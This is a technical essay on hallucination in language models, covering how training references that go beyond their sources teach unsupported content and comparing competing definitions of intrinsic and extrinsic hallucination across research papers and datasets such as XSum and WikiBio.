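# Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in language models, and how noisy reference texts teach it

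## Sources, references and how a model learns to write from them

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give the standard definition of hallucination in text generation as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. Following earlier work, they distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misstate what the source says, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither states nor implies. As one example of the danger, they note that a patient may come to harm if a system summarises the patient's information form and invents part of the summary.

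Some of these errors come from the training texts. People who write summaries, captions and reports often know things that aren't in the source document or image, and some of that knowledge ends up in what they write. Developers then train the model on their text as the correct output for that source.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages tend to split into more tokens. The German title of one of Einstein's papers, for example, has 12 words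 and 27 tokens.

A program that predicts text can also write it. It picks one token, appends it to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text and picks again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. Each choice becomes context for the later ones, so if the third word is a wrong name, it stays there and the rest of the sentence continues from it.

A neural network computes the probabilities. It is a large arrangement of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means setting those numbers. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

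### Writing from a source

Summarising an article, describing an X-ray and answering a question from a document look like different jobs. To a language model they have the same form: produce an output *y* given a source *x*. The name for this is conditional generation. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole output is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

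Each factor is the probability of one token, given the source and the tokens already written.

The source depends on the task. According to Ji and colleagues, it is the article in summarisation, a table or other non-linguistic data in data-to-text generation, and the earlier conversation (sometimes with added background sentences) in dialogue. In image description it is the picture, which enters the network as lists of numbers, much as words do. Many text systems put the source in front of the output. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) adapted an early GPT model this way in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They gave it the document followed by a cue such as "TL;DR", and used its continuation as the summary.

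Maynez and colleagues contrast such tasks with open-ended generation, like continuing a story, where the model is supposed to invent. A summariser has to stay with its document, but it uses the same next-token prediction. Every probability in the formula depends on both the source and the parameters, and the probability alone doesn't show which of them made a word likely. A year can be probable because the article gives it, or because that year appeared with similar articles in the training data.

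### Training pairs and their writers

To teach a model one of these tasks, developers collect examples of it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the usual notation for such a dataset, *N* pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each with an input and the response that the model should learn to give. For summarisation, *x* is the article and *y* is the reference, a summary that somebody has already written.

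In XSum, for example, the dataset that Maynez and colleagues studied, the references come from the news articles themselves. The dataset holds 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary, and 204,045 of the pairs are for training. Each summary is the article's introductory sentence, written by its journalist, which the dataset's creators separated from the rest. This is an easy way to collect over 200,000 professionally written sentences, but the journalists wrote them to introduce stories they had reported and never undertook to include only information found in the rest of the article.

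For the general-purpose assistants that came later, Jurafsky and Martin list four ways of making pairs:

- People write them from scratch. For part of the Aya collection, 3,000 volunteers fluent in 65 languages wrote about 204,000.
- Developers convert older datasets, including summarisation sets, by inserting their contents into templates.
- Developers take the guidelines that annotators once worked from and use them to prompt a language model for new examples.
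- Language models help at every stage, from rewording the questions to drafting the answers.

Models increasingly write the references that other models learn from. According to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, human-written sets as small as 10,000 examples gave the best results soon after ChatGPT appeared, while large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. The difficulty remains, because a large model that writes answers for a smaller one can also use knowledge that the smaller one lacks.

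### What pretraining and fine-tuning contribute

Developers first pretrain most current models to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and only later train them on pairs of sources and references. Llama 3.1 405B was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Nobody has to label this text, because the token that actually comes next is the right answer. As a model gets better at prediction, it also acquires a good deal of knowledge. To complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", for example, it has to learn that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. Jurafsky and Martin point out that web text also contains documents together with their summaries, so models get some practice at summarising during pretraining.

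A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a similar request about the theory of gravity, which is a reasonable way to continue a list of requests but doesn't answer the one it was given.

Developers address this with fine-tuning, which continues the training on pairs for a particular task, or for many tasks at once, with the same next-token objective. The model reads the source and the instruction as context, but unlike in pretraining, training corrects only its predictions of the reference's tokens. Fine-tuning steps are also smaller, usually a tenth to a hundredth the size of a pretraining step, according to the RLHF Book.

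Further training stages often follow. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, which trains a model towards the better of two responses, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Older summarisers were trained in fewer stages. One of the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested started from random parameters and was trained only on the XSum pairs, while another of similar design started from a pretrained network.

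According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and capability, and later training, such as fine-tuning, mostly selects a format. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a lot of further training, which would be odd if only the format were missing. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make the claim measurable by asking how short a program can be and still bring a given model to strong performance on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. Later training still mattered, because reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude.

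The tasks tested were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result does not settle what a summariser learns from its references. But if fine-tuning is better at teaching what a good output looks like than at supplying facts, references full of facts that are not in the source could teach a model that summaries contain such facts without teaching it the facts themselves.

### How training raises the probability of the reference

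The training step is simple enough to follow in words. Take one pair, an article and its reference.

1. The network receives the article and computes probabilities for the first token of the summary.
2. The training program looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that really comes first in the reference. The lower it was, the larger the penalty (the negative logarithm of that probability).
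3. The program moves on to the second token. It supplies the reference's true first token as context, whatever the network would have chosen. This practice is called teacher forcing.
4. At the end of the reference, the program averages the penalties and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made them smaller.

After the shift, the network gives the reference a somewhat higher probability for that article. The probabilities at each position must add up to one, so the alternatives become less likely. These effects accumulate over many thousands of pairs, and the network also becomes more likely to produce text like the references for articles it has never processed.

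The penalty depends only on the probability the model gives to the reference's tokens. None of the four steps compares the reference with the article. Maynez and colleagues make the point more cautiously, writing that training of this sort "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". If the reference contains a year that the article omits, the update raises the probability of that year just as it would for a word copied from the article's first paragraph.

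### Choosing the output

Training leaves the model with probabilities, and something still has to turn them into a text. This step is called decoding. Suppose a source says only that rain will reach Leeds tomorrow, and a model has to write a three-word headline. The probabilities here are invented:

| Words so far | Next word and its probability |
|---|---|
| (none) | Rain 0.6, Heavy 0.4 |
| Rain | expected 0.4, likely 0.3, forecast 0.3 |
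| Heavy | rain 0.9, showers 0.1 |
| Rain expected | tomorrow 0.6, soon 0.4 |
| Heavy rain | tomorrow 0.9, soon 0.1 |

*Greedy choice* takes the most probable word each time. It produces the headline "Rain expected tomorrow", which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144.

*Beam search* keeps several partial outputs at each step. If it keeps two, they are "Rain" and "Heavy" after the first word. After the second, the two most probable are "Heavy rain" (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) and "Rain expected" (0.24). After the third, "Heavy rain tomorrow" is the most probable, at 0.324, more than twice the probability of the greedy headline. Greedy search missed this headline because it discarded "Heavy" at the first word.

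*Sampling* draws each word at random in proportion to its probability. On average, 100 runs would produce "Heavy rain tomorrow" about 32 times, "Rain expected tomorrow" about 14 times, and something else the rest of the time.

Sampling is the most common way to generate text with large language models. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, and beam search suits tightly constrained tasks such as translation. But plain sampling can produce strange sentences, because a real vocabulary has so many unlikely tokens that together they come up fairly often. Developers therefore usually adjust a setting called temperature to shift probability toward the likelier tokens before sampling. In the textbook's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which makes sampling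 nearly greedy.

The source in the Leeds example does not mention heavy rain. Beam search found the more probable headline, which was the unsupported one. With different probabilities, it would have found the faithful headline instead. Decoding searches for text to which the model assigns high probability, so it favors text supported by the source only to the extent that training has made such text more probable.

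### When one text supports another

Researchers use the idea of entailment to judge whether "heavy", or any longer claim, has support. One text entails another when the truth of the first makes the second true. In linguistics, this relation allows no exceptions. Language technology uses a looser version, which Poliak (2020) traces in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*. The guidelines for an early dataset required annotators to reject a statement if any part of it could not be inferred from the text, but to accept inferences that were very probable, even if not certain.

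In one positive example from these datasets, the premise is that Kessler's team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries. The annotators judged that this entails that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults in 14 countries. The second statement does not entail the first, because "more than 60,000" does not specify the exact figure. The annotators' judgment is also looser than strict logical entailment, since some adults might have been interviewed twice.

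In a negative example, the first sentence describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the second calls him a Wimbledon champion. The second sentence is true, but the first does not entail it, because many professionals never won Wimbledon. A reader who accepts the inference is relying on what they already know about Becker.

When the first text is the source and the second is the output, this tests whether the source supports the output. The Becker pair shows why support and truth need separate terms.

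### What the writer knew

A journalist might well introduce an article about Becker with "the former Wimbledon champion" and not mention his Wimbledon win in the article itself. In a similar example from XSum, the article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for the London mayoral race, and the reference adds the year of the election, 2016, which the article doesn't give. The journalist knew the year and was right to include it. Maynez and colleagues note that XSum's summaries often contain true information that is missing from the article.

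Ji and colleagues call the mismatch source-reference divergence and regard it as the main way data leads to hallucination. A related mismatch can arise without a source. Fine-tuning trains a chatbot to imitate answers, and Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stick to What You Know* that those answers may require knowledge the model never firmly acquired in pretraining.

The training program receives the article and the finished sentence, but not the reporter's notes or the knowledge from years of following London politics that led the reporter to write "2016". Each update still makes the model more likely to produce that sentence when given that article. What does a model learn when the writer of the reference knew things that are not in the source?

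## What counts as intrinsic and what as extrinsic

To find out what a model learns from noisy references, researchers have to count the unsupported content in both the references and the model's outputs. Most also classify that content as intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. Both terms have been in use since 2020, but their definitions have changed enough that a detail added to a summary is extrinsic in one well-known scheme and intrinsic in another.

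### Two definitions that refer to the source

Maynez and colleagues call a summary hallucinated if it contains at least one span (one or more consecutive words) that the document does not support. Paraphrases of the document count as supported, and so does anything a reader can infer from it. A summary can be dull or clumsy and still be fully faithful.

They then sort the unsupported spans "by the information source". Intrinsic hallucinations come from "synthesizing content using the information present in the input document". The summary takes terms or concepts from the document and misrepresents them. Extrinsic hallucinations are "model generations that ignore the source material altogether". In the examples, each can be identified by a term that the document never introduces.

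They also suggest a cause for each. A model that represents the document poorly will fail at the inferences summarising requires and combine parts of the document wrongly. A model that draws too little on the document when choosing words will behave more like an open-ended text generator and add information the document doesn't contain.

Ji and colleagues adopt these categories but define them differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if the output "contradicts the source content", and extrinsic if the output "cannot be verified from the source content" because the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

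Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations by where the material came from, while Ji and colleagues classify them by whether the source contradicts them. Entailment classifiers commonly label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Contradiction corresponds to Ji's intrinsic class and neutral to the extrinsic one. These labels don't show where a word came from.

### One clinical note under both tests

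Suppose a doctor writes this note: "Cough for three days. No fever. Chest clear. Rest and fluids." A model summarises it as "The patient has had a cough for three weeks and has no known allergies."

The allergy claim is the easiest to classify, because both tests make it extrinsic. The note doesn't mention allergies, so the material came from somewhere else, and the note neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. The patient may have no allergies, but establishing that would take another record or a question to the patient. The phrase also suggests that somebody has already asked about allergies, which the note gives no reason to believe.

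The cough error is harder to classify than it looks. It is intrinsic on Ji's test, because a cough that began three days ago has not lasted three weeks, so the output contradicts the note. On Maynez's test, the answer depends on which words the annotator marks. The error seems intrinsic because the summary misrepresents the cough and its duration, which are both in the note. But an annotator who marks only the wrong word will mark "weeks", which occurs nowhere in the note, and the error is then extrinsic under the rule about terms that the document never introduces. If the note had ended with "Review in three weeks", the error would be intrinsic on both tests, since the model would have attached one of the note's own phrases to the wrong fact.

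A workable rule combines the two tests. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misstates the source, which includes combining the source's own material wrongly, and extrinsic if it adds to the source. The three-week cough is then intrinsic whichever words the annotator marks, because the note gives a duration and the output gets it wrong. This is the safest way to read the two terms in work on summarisation unless an author names another scheme.

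### Cases where the tests disagree

Several systems also made errors that are hard to classify when summarizing the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination, the source of the added-year example. One system wrote about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name is not in the article. Under the contradiction test it is intrinsic, because the article calls Goldsmith Zac and the summary gives the same man another first name. There would be no contradiction if Nigel Goldsmith were a different person, as he might be, but then the output would hardly be a summary of this article.

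The year 2016 is extrinsic on both tests because it isn't in the article and nothing in the article contradicts it. It is also true, and the article comes close to supporting it. The article mentions that the current mayor will step down "next year", so a reader who knew the publication date could have worked out the year.

Another system called Goldsmith a "Former London mayoral candidate", and a third wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Here the two tests' labels are reversed. Maynez and colleagues call both phrases intrinsic because the systems used only terms from the article but combined them into claims it doesn't confirm. Under Ji's definition, the Goldsmith claim is extrinsic because the article neither confirms nor rules out that he had stood before.

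A similar case involves a true claim. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting them. A journalist who knows the connection writes "President Obama" in the summary. They count this as intrinsic because both the name and the office appear in the article. Under the contradiction test it is extrinsic, because nothing in the article contradicts it. An annotator who accepts looser inferences from the article might not count it as a hallucination at all.

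In the best-known example from Ji and colleagues, the source gives 2019 as the year the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the summary gives 2021. They label this error intrinsic because it contradicts the source. But 2021 doesn't appear in the source, just as 2016 doesn't appear in the Goldsmith article, so both dates would be extrinsic under a test based on terms. They differ because 2021 replaces a date that the source supplies, while 2016 fills a gap. A reader who has only the source article can therefore tell that 2021 is an error but can't judge 2016.

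Most of Ji's other examples follow the same logic. A hotel listing with a "moderate" price range becomes a hotel in a "high" price range (intrinsic), or a moderately priced hotel "in san diego" (extrinsic). In one example that doesn't quite fit, a system in a conversation about tennis had background text naming Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, and replied that it liked "Roger Nadal" the most. Ji and colleagues label this intrinsic too, although "wrongly combined" describes it better than "contradicted".

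Trained annotators found it fairly hard to sort hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues ran two pilot studies with their annotators, then had three people judge each summary. Agreement on whether each word was faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on whether a summary was true, with Wikipedia and Google available, ranged from 0.88 to 0.91. Part of the difficulty was deciding which words to mark. Researchers who later reused these annotations noticed that when a summary missed the point of the article, annotators had often marked all of it as one hallucinated span, including names that the article did support.

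### Support and truth

The statement about Becker was true but unsupported, and a claim can also be supported but false. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries with expert annotations, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that repeats this is faithful but false, while one that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful.

The same can happen with the clinical note. If the doctor meant weeks but wrote "days", the model's "three weeks" is right about the patient but misstates the note, which makes it a true intrinsic hallucination. These are rare. Maynez and colleagues had people assess summaries from four systems, and for each system, between 0.4% and 1.8% of the summaries contained intrinsic hallucinations but were still true.

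The vocabulary is not quite settled. Ji and colleagues use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world, but they note that other researchers define factuality as agreement with the source too, which makes the two words synonyms.

### The dispute over true additions

Researchers who agree that "2016" is true but unsupported still disagree about whether including it is a fault. Maynez and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus, but they consider hallucinations acceptable when these lead to better summaries that are factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. They argue that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and that a summary for a particular audience should reflect an understanding of that audience.

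Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) make a stronger case for the permissive side in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, because they base it on counts. They extracted 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) from 800 summaries that the model BART had written for XSum articles. They checked whether the article supported each entity and looked up the ones it didn't support.

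| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.69% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.54% |
| Unsupported and not true | 421 | 14.83% |
| Intrinsic | 55 | 1.94% |

In one case the article mentioned only a "Mr Juncker" who had spoken to the European Parliament. The summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", and both the title and the first name were correct. In another, the summary placed a Sydney siege at "the Waverley cafe", but it had happened at the Lindt Cafe. Slightly more than half of the unsupported entities were true, excluding the intrinsic cases.

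Maynez and colleagues found instead that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. But they studied different models, and their annotators judged whole summaries, counting a summary as correct only if everything in it was true. One system correctly added "2016" to the Goldsmith summary but also changed his name to "Zac Goldwin", so the summary would have been judged erroneous despite the correct year.

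Keeping the true additions and removing the false ones requires some signal beyond the source. Cao and colleagues get one from two probabilities for each entity *e*, where *c* is the rest of the summary and *S* is the article:

prior = p(e | c)  posterior = p(e | c, S)

An entity's prior probability comes from a model that doesn't have the article, and its posterior from one that does. The method assumes that the article should give little extra evidence for a false entity. False entities had low values on both, while supported entities and true additions mostly had high posteriors. A simple classifier labels a new entity using the 30 labelled entities most like it in these two probabilities and in whether they appear in the article. It correctly judged whether an entity was true in 91% of cases, compared with 86% for the best of five other methods. Its accuracy at detecting whether an entity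 was supported was about 93%, exactly the same as checking whether the entity appeared in the article.

They then trained a summariser with a penalty for every reference entity that the classifier labelled false. With a mild penalty, the share of output entities not found in the article fell from 42.0% to 37.2%, and the share labelled true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%. The second improvement is probably overstated, since the same classifier was used to set the penalty and evaluate the output. Two independent measures of faithfulness improved less, from 25.9 to 26.5 and from 34.6 to 37.3.

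On the strict view, a summary should contain only what its source supports. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats even helpful additions with caution, because nobody can verify them from the source. They find that tolerance is very low in summarisation and data-to-text generation, and higher in open conversation, where a system also has to be engaging. RAGTruth, a set of model responses in which people marked the unsupported spans, follows the strict view. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that a correct statement in RAGTruth still counts as hallucinated if the supplied text doesn't support it.

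The strict rule also has a practical argument in its favour, because people read summaries largely to avoid reading the source and so can't tell a true addition from a false one. It can be applied with only the source and the summary, while the permissive rule also requires a public record, so how well the permissive rule works depends on the subject. Cao and colleagues labelled an entity non-factual when a search turned up nothing for or against it. That is reasonable for a Commission President, but a patient's allergies are on no public website, so "no known allergies" would get the same label whether or not it was true.

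Bao and colleagues try to accommodate both sides by grading hallucinations:

- *Questionable*: not clearly a hallucination, and people may classify it differently.
- *Benign*: clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome.
- *Unwanted*: clearly a hallucination and not benign. It is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it, and extrinsic if it is neither supported by the passage, nor inferable from it, nor factual.

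"Extrinsic" is therefore narrower here than in either of the older schemes. It covers only false or unfounded additions, so the true "2016" would be benign. Some examples fit more than one category. World knowledge supports describing the water as odourless, which suggests the description is benign, but the passage contradicts it, which suggests it is unwanted and intrinsic. In such cases, the description counts as benign if a reader would welcome the correction.

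How much the grading matters shows in the rankings. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled summaries of 66 passages by each of ten models. The passages were difficult ones, chosen because automatic detectors had disagreed about the summaries, so the rates are not typical of ordinary use. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one hallucination, counted two ways, for three of the ten:

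| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.34% (1st) | 65.57% (tied 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.26% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 49.18% (4th) | 83.61% (tied 7th) |

For about a fifth of Claude-3.5-Sonnet's summaries, the worst thing annotators found was a benign addition. Counting those additions as errors moves it from a middling summariser to one of the poorer ones.

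The finer labels were also less reliable. Annotators agreed at 0.748 (on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect) when the comparison covered only the consistent and unwanted classes. Agreement fell to 0.58 when benign was merged into consistent and questionable was kept as a third class. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, it was sometimes as low as zero. Whether a reader would welcome an addition depends on the reader. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a questionnaire for users, makes the related criticism that all such taxonomies give the same label to a hedged addition that the user notices and discounts as to a confident one that the user acts on.

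### When there is no source

Neither of the original tests works when someone asks a chatbot who won a prize, because the chatbot has no document to contradict and everything in its answer is an addition. Ji and colleagues had already found this problem in question answering, which had no standard definition of hallucination. They observed that researchers in that area mostly studied "intrinsic" errors and treated world knowledge as the source.

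One response was to drop the source from the definition. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that recent work on large models used "hallucination" only for statements that were non-factual or that nobody could verify, because true additions can be helpful. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, define hallucination as false information that a language model outputs. By that definition, "2016" is not a hallucination, but a summary that faithfully repeats an article's mistake contains one.

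Other authors use the same two terms with different meanings. Weng (2024), in *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, first requires output to have a basis in the pretraining data. Because searching that data for conflicts every time a model answers is impractical, Weng treats the data as a stand-in for world knowledge and in practice asks whether the output is factual. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt. In their example, a model asked to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it contradicts "the training data or external reality". These are two different standards, because training data can be wrong or out of date.

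Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, choose the training data. An extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. An intrinsic one is output that is inconsistent with the input. They want to keep hallucination apart from factuality, which requires an outside authority on what is true. Hallucination, as they define it, is a matter between a model's output and the material the model has had. Their examples show what follows:

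- A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 that is wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so it is a factuality problem and no hallucination.
- A user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which doesn't exist, and the model describes its collection of novels. This is extrinsic.
- A user supplies a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris. This is true, and intrinsic.

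The third answer would be intrinsic for Ji as well, but Bang and colleagues classify added details the opposite way. They count anything the input does not support as intrinsic, including statements in a summary that "do not exist in the source query". "No known allergies" is therefore intrinsic under their definition, though it is extrinsic under both older ones. They describe their definitions as aligned with the original categories, with the "given source" clarified for each. The change is easy to miss, perhaps because Ji is an author of both works.

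The new meanings of the two terms have spread. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, define extrinsic hallucinations as output that the training data does not support. They credit this definition to Ji's survey, but that survey compares output with the source, not the training data. Agnimo and colleagues also adopt the new meanings, and they trace the change correctly. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the old meanings. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes intrinsic hallucinations as arising from internal inconsistency, which matches neither the old meaning nor the new one.

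Training data is a difficult standard to apply because developers rarely publish it, and nobody can read trillions of tokens to decide how to label an output. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and invent things that no training set could contain. Agnimo and colleagues accept this as a documented approximation but note that it remains imperfect for long answers. Bang and colleagues also do not count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats a widespread myth is not hallucinating under their definition.

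### Factuality and faithfulness as the main division

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses factuality and faithfulness hallucination as its two main classes. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or makes a claim that those facts can't verify, while a faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or from the rest of the output.

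Factuality hallucinations either contradict known facts or fabricate new ones. Naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone is a contradiction, while blaming the construction of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger" is a fabrication, since no such animal existed. There are three kinds of faithfulness hallucination. In *instruction inconsistency*, the model does the wrong task, such as answering a question it was supposed to translate. In *context inconsistency*, it departs from the supplied material, as when a passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and the model's summary places it in mountain ranges. In *logical inconsistency*, the output contradicts itself, as when the model derives 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3.

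Huang and colleagues have no separate class for added details. Their Nile example is a contradiction, but they also use "context inconsistency" for a model that assumes a nurse is female when the user's text gives no gender. In another example, a summary changes the source's "Dr. Kim" to "Dr. Kim from South Korea", a hallucination they attribute to the model inferring nationality from a surname. Their faithfulness category therefore includes both additions and contradictions and does not make the distinction that matters most for noisy references.

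Bang and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues' scheme mixes hallucination with factuality and does not consider consistency with the training data. For example, when a model says that Edison invented the light bulb, Huang and colleagues call this a factuality hallucination and trace the error to how often the claim appears in training data. Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination, for that same reason.

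Hajji and colleagues also raise a weaker objection, that a division into factuality and faithfulness automatically counts any correct output as faithful, even if it contradicts the input. In their example, the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model correctly answers 1998. But Huang and colleagues would classify that answer as a context inconsistency, and Maynez and colleagues had already distinguished whether a statement is true from whether the input supports it in 2020, to deal with such cases.

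### Naming the standard

Hallucination has so many meanings that a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers checked the output against. Agnimo and colleagues warn that comparisons of performance across benchmarks are partly comparisons of definitions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summarisation might call this a hallucination, while those who study general question answering might not.

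Their remedy is to make every evaluation specify three things: a reference world *W*, which fixes what counts as true; a view, the part of that world available to the model; and a conflict policy *P*, which decides which information wins when two pieces disagree. Each claim *c* in an output then comes out as true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

T(x, c) = false, for some claim c in the output, given input x, world W and policy P

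The reply about Holmes is false if the passage is taken as the world, but true if real-world facts are. Asking evaluators to state which world they use is hard to fault, but defining hallucination relative to that world creates a problem for additions. Liu and colleagues hold that a claim nobody can evaluate should count as unknown, and that unknown claims are not automatically hallucinations. If the clinical note is the world, "no known allergies" is unknown, and the standard example of an extrinsic hallucination no longer qualifies. Evaluators could avoid this by adding a rule that the source is complete, so that its omission of a point counts against any claim about it. Liu and colleagues say their scheme contains all the earlier definitions, but it doesn't include this rule by default, so evaluators would have to state it.

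The table shows how five of the schemes classify four outputs, assuming that the patient is allergic to penicillin and that Obama was in office when the article appeared.

| Scheme | "Cough for three weeks" (note: three days) | "No known allergies" (note: silent) | "President Obama" (article: man and office unconnected) | A description of the Storyhouse bookshop (no source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
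| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic, if the whole phrase is the span | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | No label |
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | No label, unless world knowledge is the source |
| Bao and colleagues | Unwanted, intrinsic | Unwanted, extrinsic | Benign | No label |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness: context inconsistency | Faithfulness: context inconsistency | Faithfulness: context inconsistency | Factuality: fabrication |

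## References that say more than their sources, and what models return

Developers who need hundreds of thousands of training pairs often use existing texts as references, such as news introductions, match reports and encyclopaedia entries, and pair each one with something that can serve as its source. The writers had no reason to limit themselves to a source that someone else would choose later. Researchers have checked several well-known datasets and found that in most of them, the majority of references contain something the source does not support.

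### Pairing texts automatically

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, describe how they built XSum from BBC articles. They wanted summaries that no system could produce by copying sentences from the article, so they used each article's opening sentence as its summary. A program could extract that sentence automatically because the BBC's pages give it its own HTML label. About 36% of the words in these references do not occur in the rest of the article, compared with 17% for summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. A new word does not prove that the content is unsupported, since paraphrases also use new words. In the paper's example, the reference places a fatal emergency landing on a beach in Portugal, and the article supports this by placing it on a beach south-west of Lisbon.

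Removing the reference sentence from each XSum article creates some of the divergence. The full BBC article always supports the reference, because the reference is one of its sentences. Reporters also tend to introduce people at the start and then assume readers know who they are. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on testing news summaries for faithfulness, gives an example that fits this pattern. The source mentions only a "Ms Wood", who blamed the Conservatives for their claims about the Scottish National Party. The reference adds that her first name is Leanne and that she leads the Welsh party Plaid Cymru.

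WikiBio, a dataset for writing biographies from tables, has a similar history. Its creators took 728,321 infoboxes (the fact tables beside Wikipedia articles) and paired each with the first sentence of the same article. The infobox for Michael Dahlquist lists his dates, his birth in Seattle, his death in Illinois and his work as a drummer. In the reference, he is a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the band isn't in the table.

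In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues asked three crowdworkers per table-reference pair from WikiBio whether the reference mentions only what a reader can infer from the table. By majority vote, 62% of the references went beyond their tables. This figure is rough, since the workers' agreement was only 0.30 on Fleiss's kappa, partly because they disagreed about what a table implies. Later papers, including *Sticking to the Facts* (2019), repeat it as a plain fact about WikiBio.

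ToTTo, another table dataset, pairs tables with text even more loosely. According to *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), a program searches the whole Wikipedia page for a sentence similar to the table. The sentence it picks may contain a "he" or "there" that refers to something elsewhere on the page.

Automatic collection doesn't always produce references this noisy. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset also comes from news websites, but its references are the bullet-point highlights that accompany the articles. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had three crowdworkers judge whether each of 100 references from each dataset was faithful. The average score was 0.84 for CNN/Daily Mail and 0.37 for XSum, where 1 would mean that every judge found every reference faithful. Journalists or editors wrote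 both sets, so the difference is probably because the highlights were written to condense the article, whereas XSum's references were written as its opening sentence.

### Writers with other information

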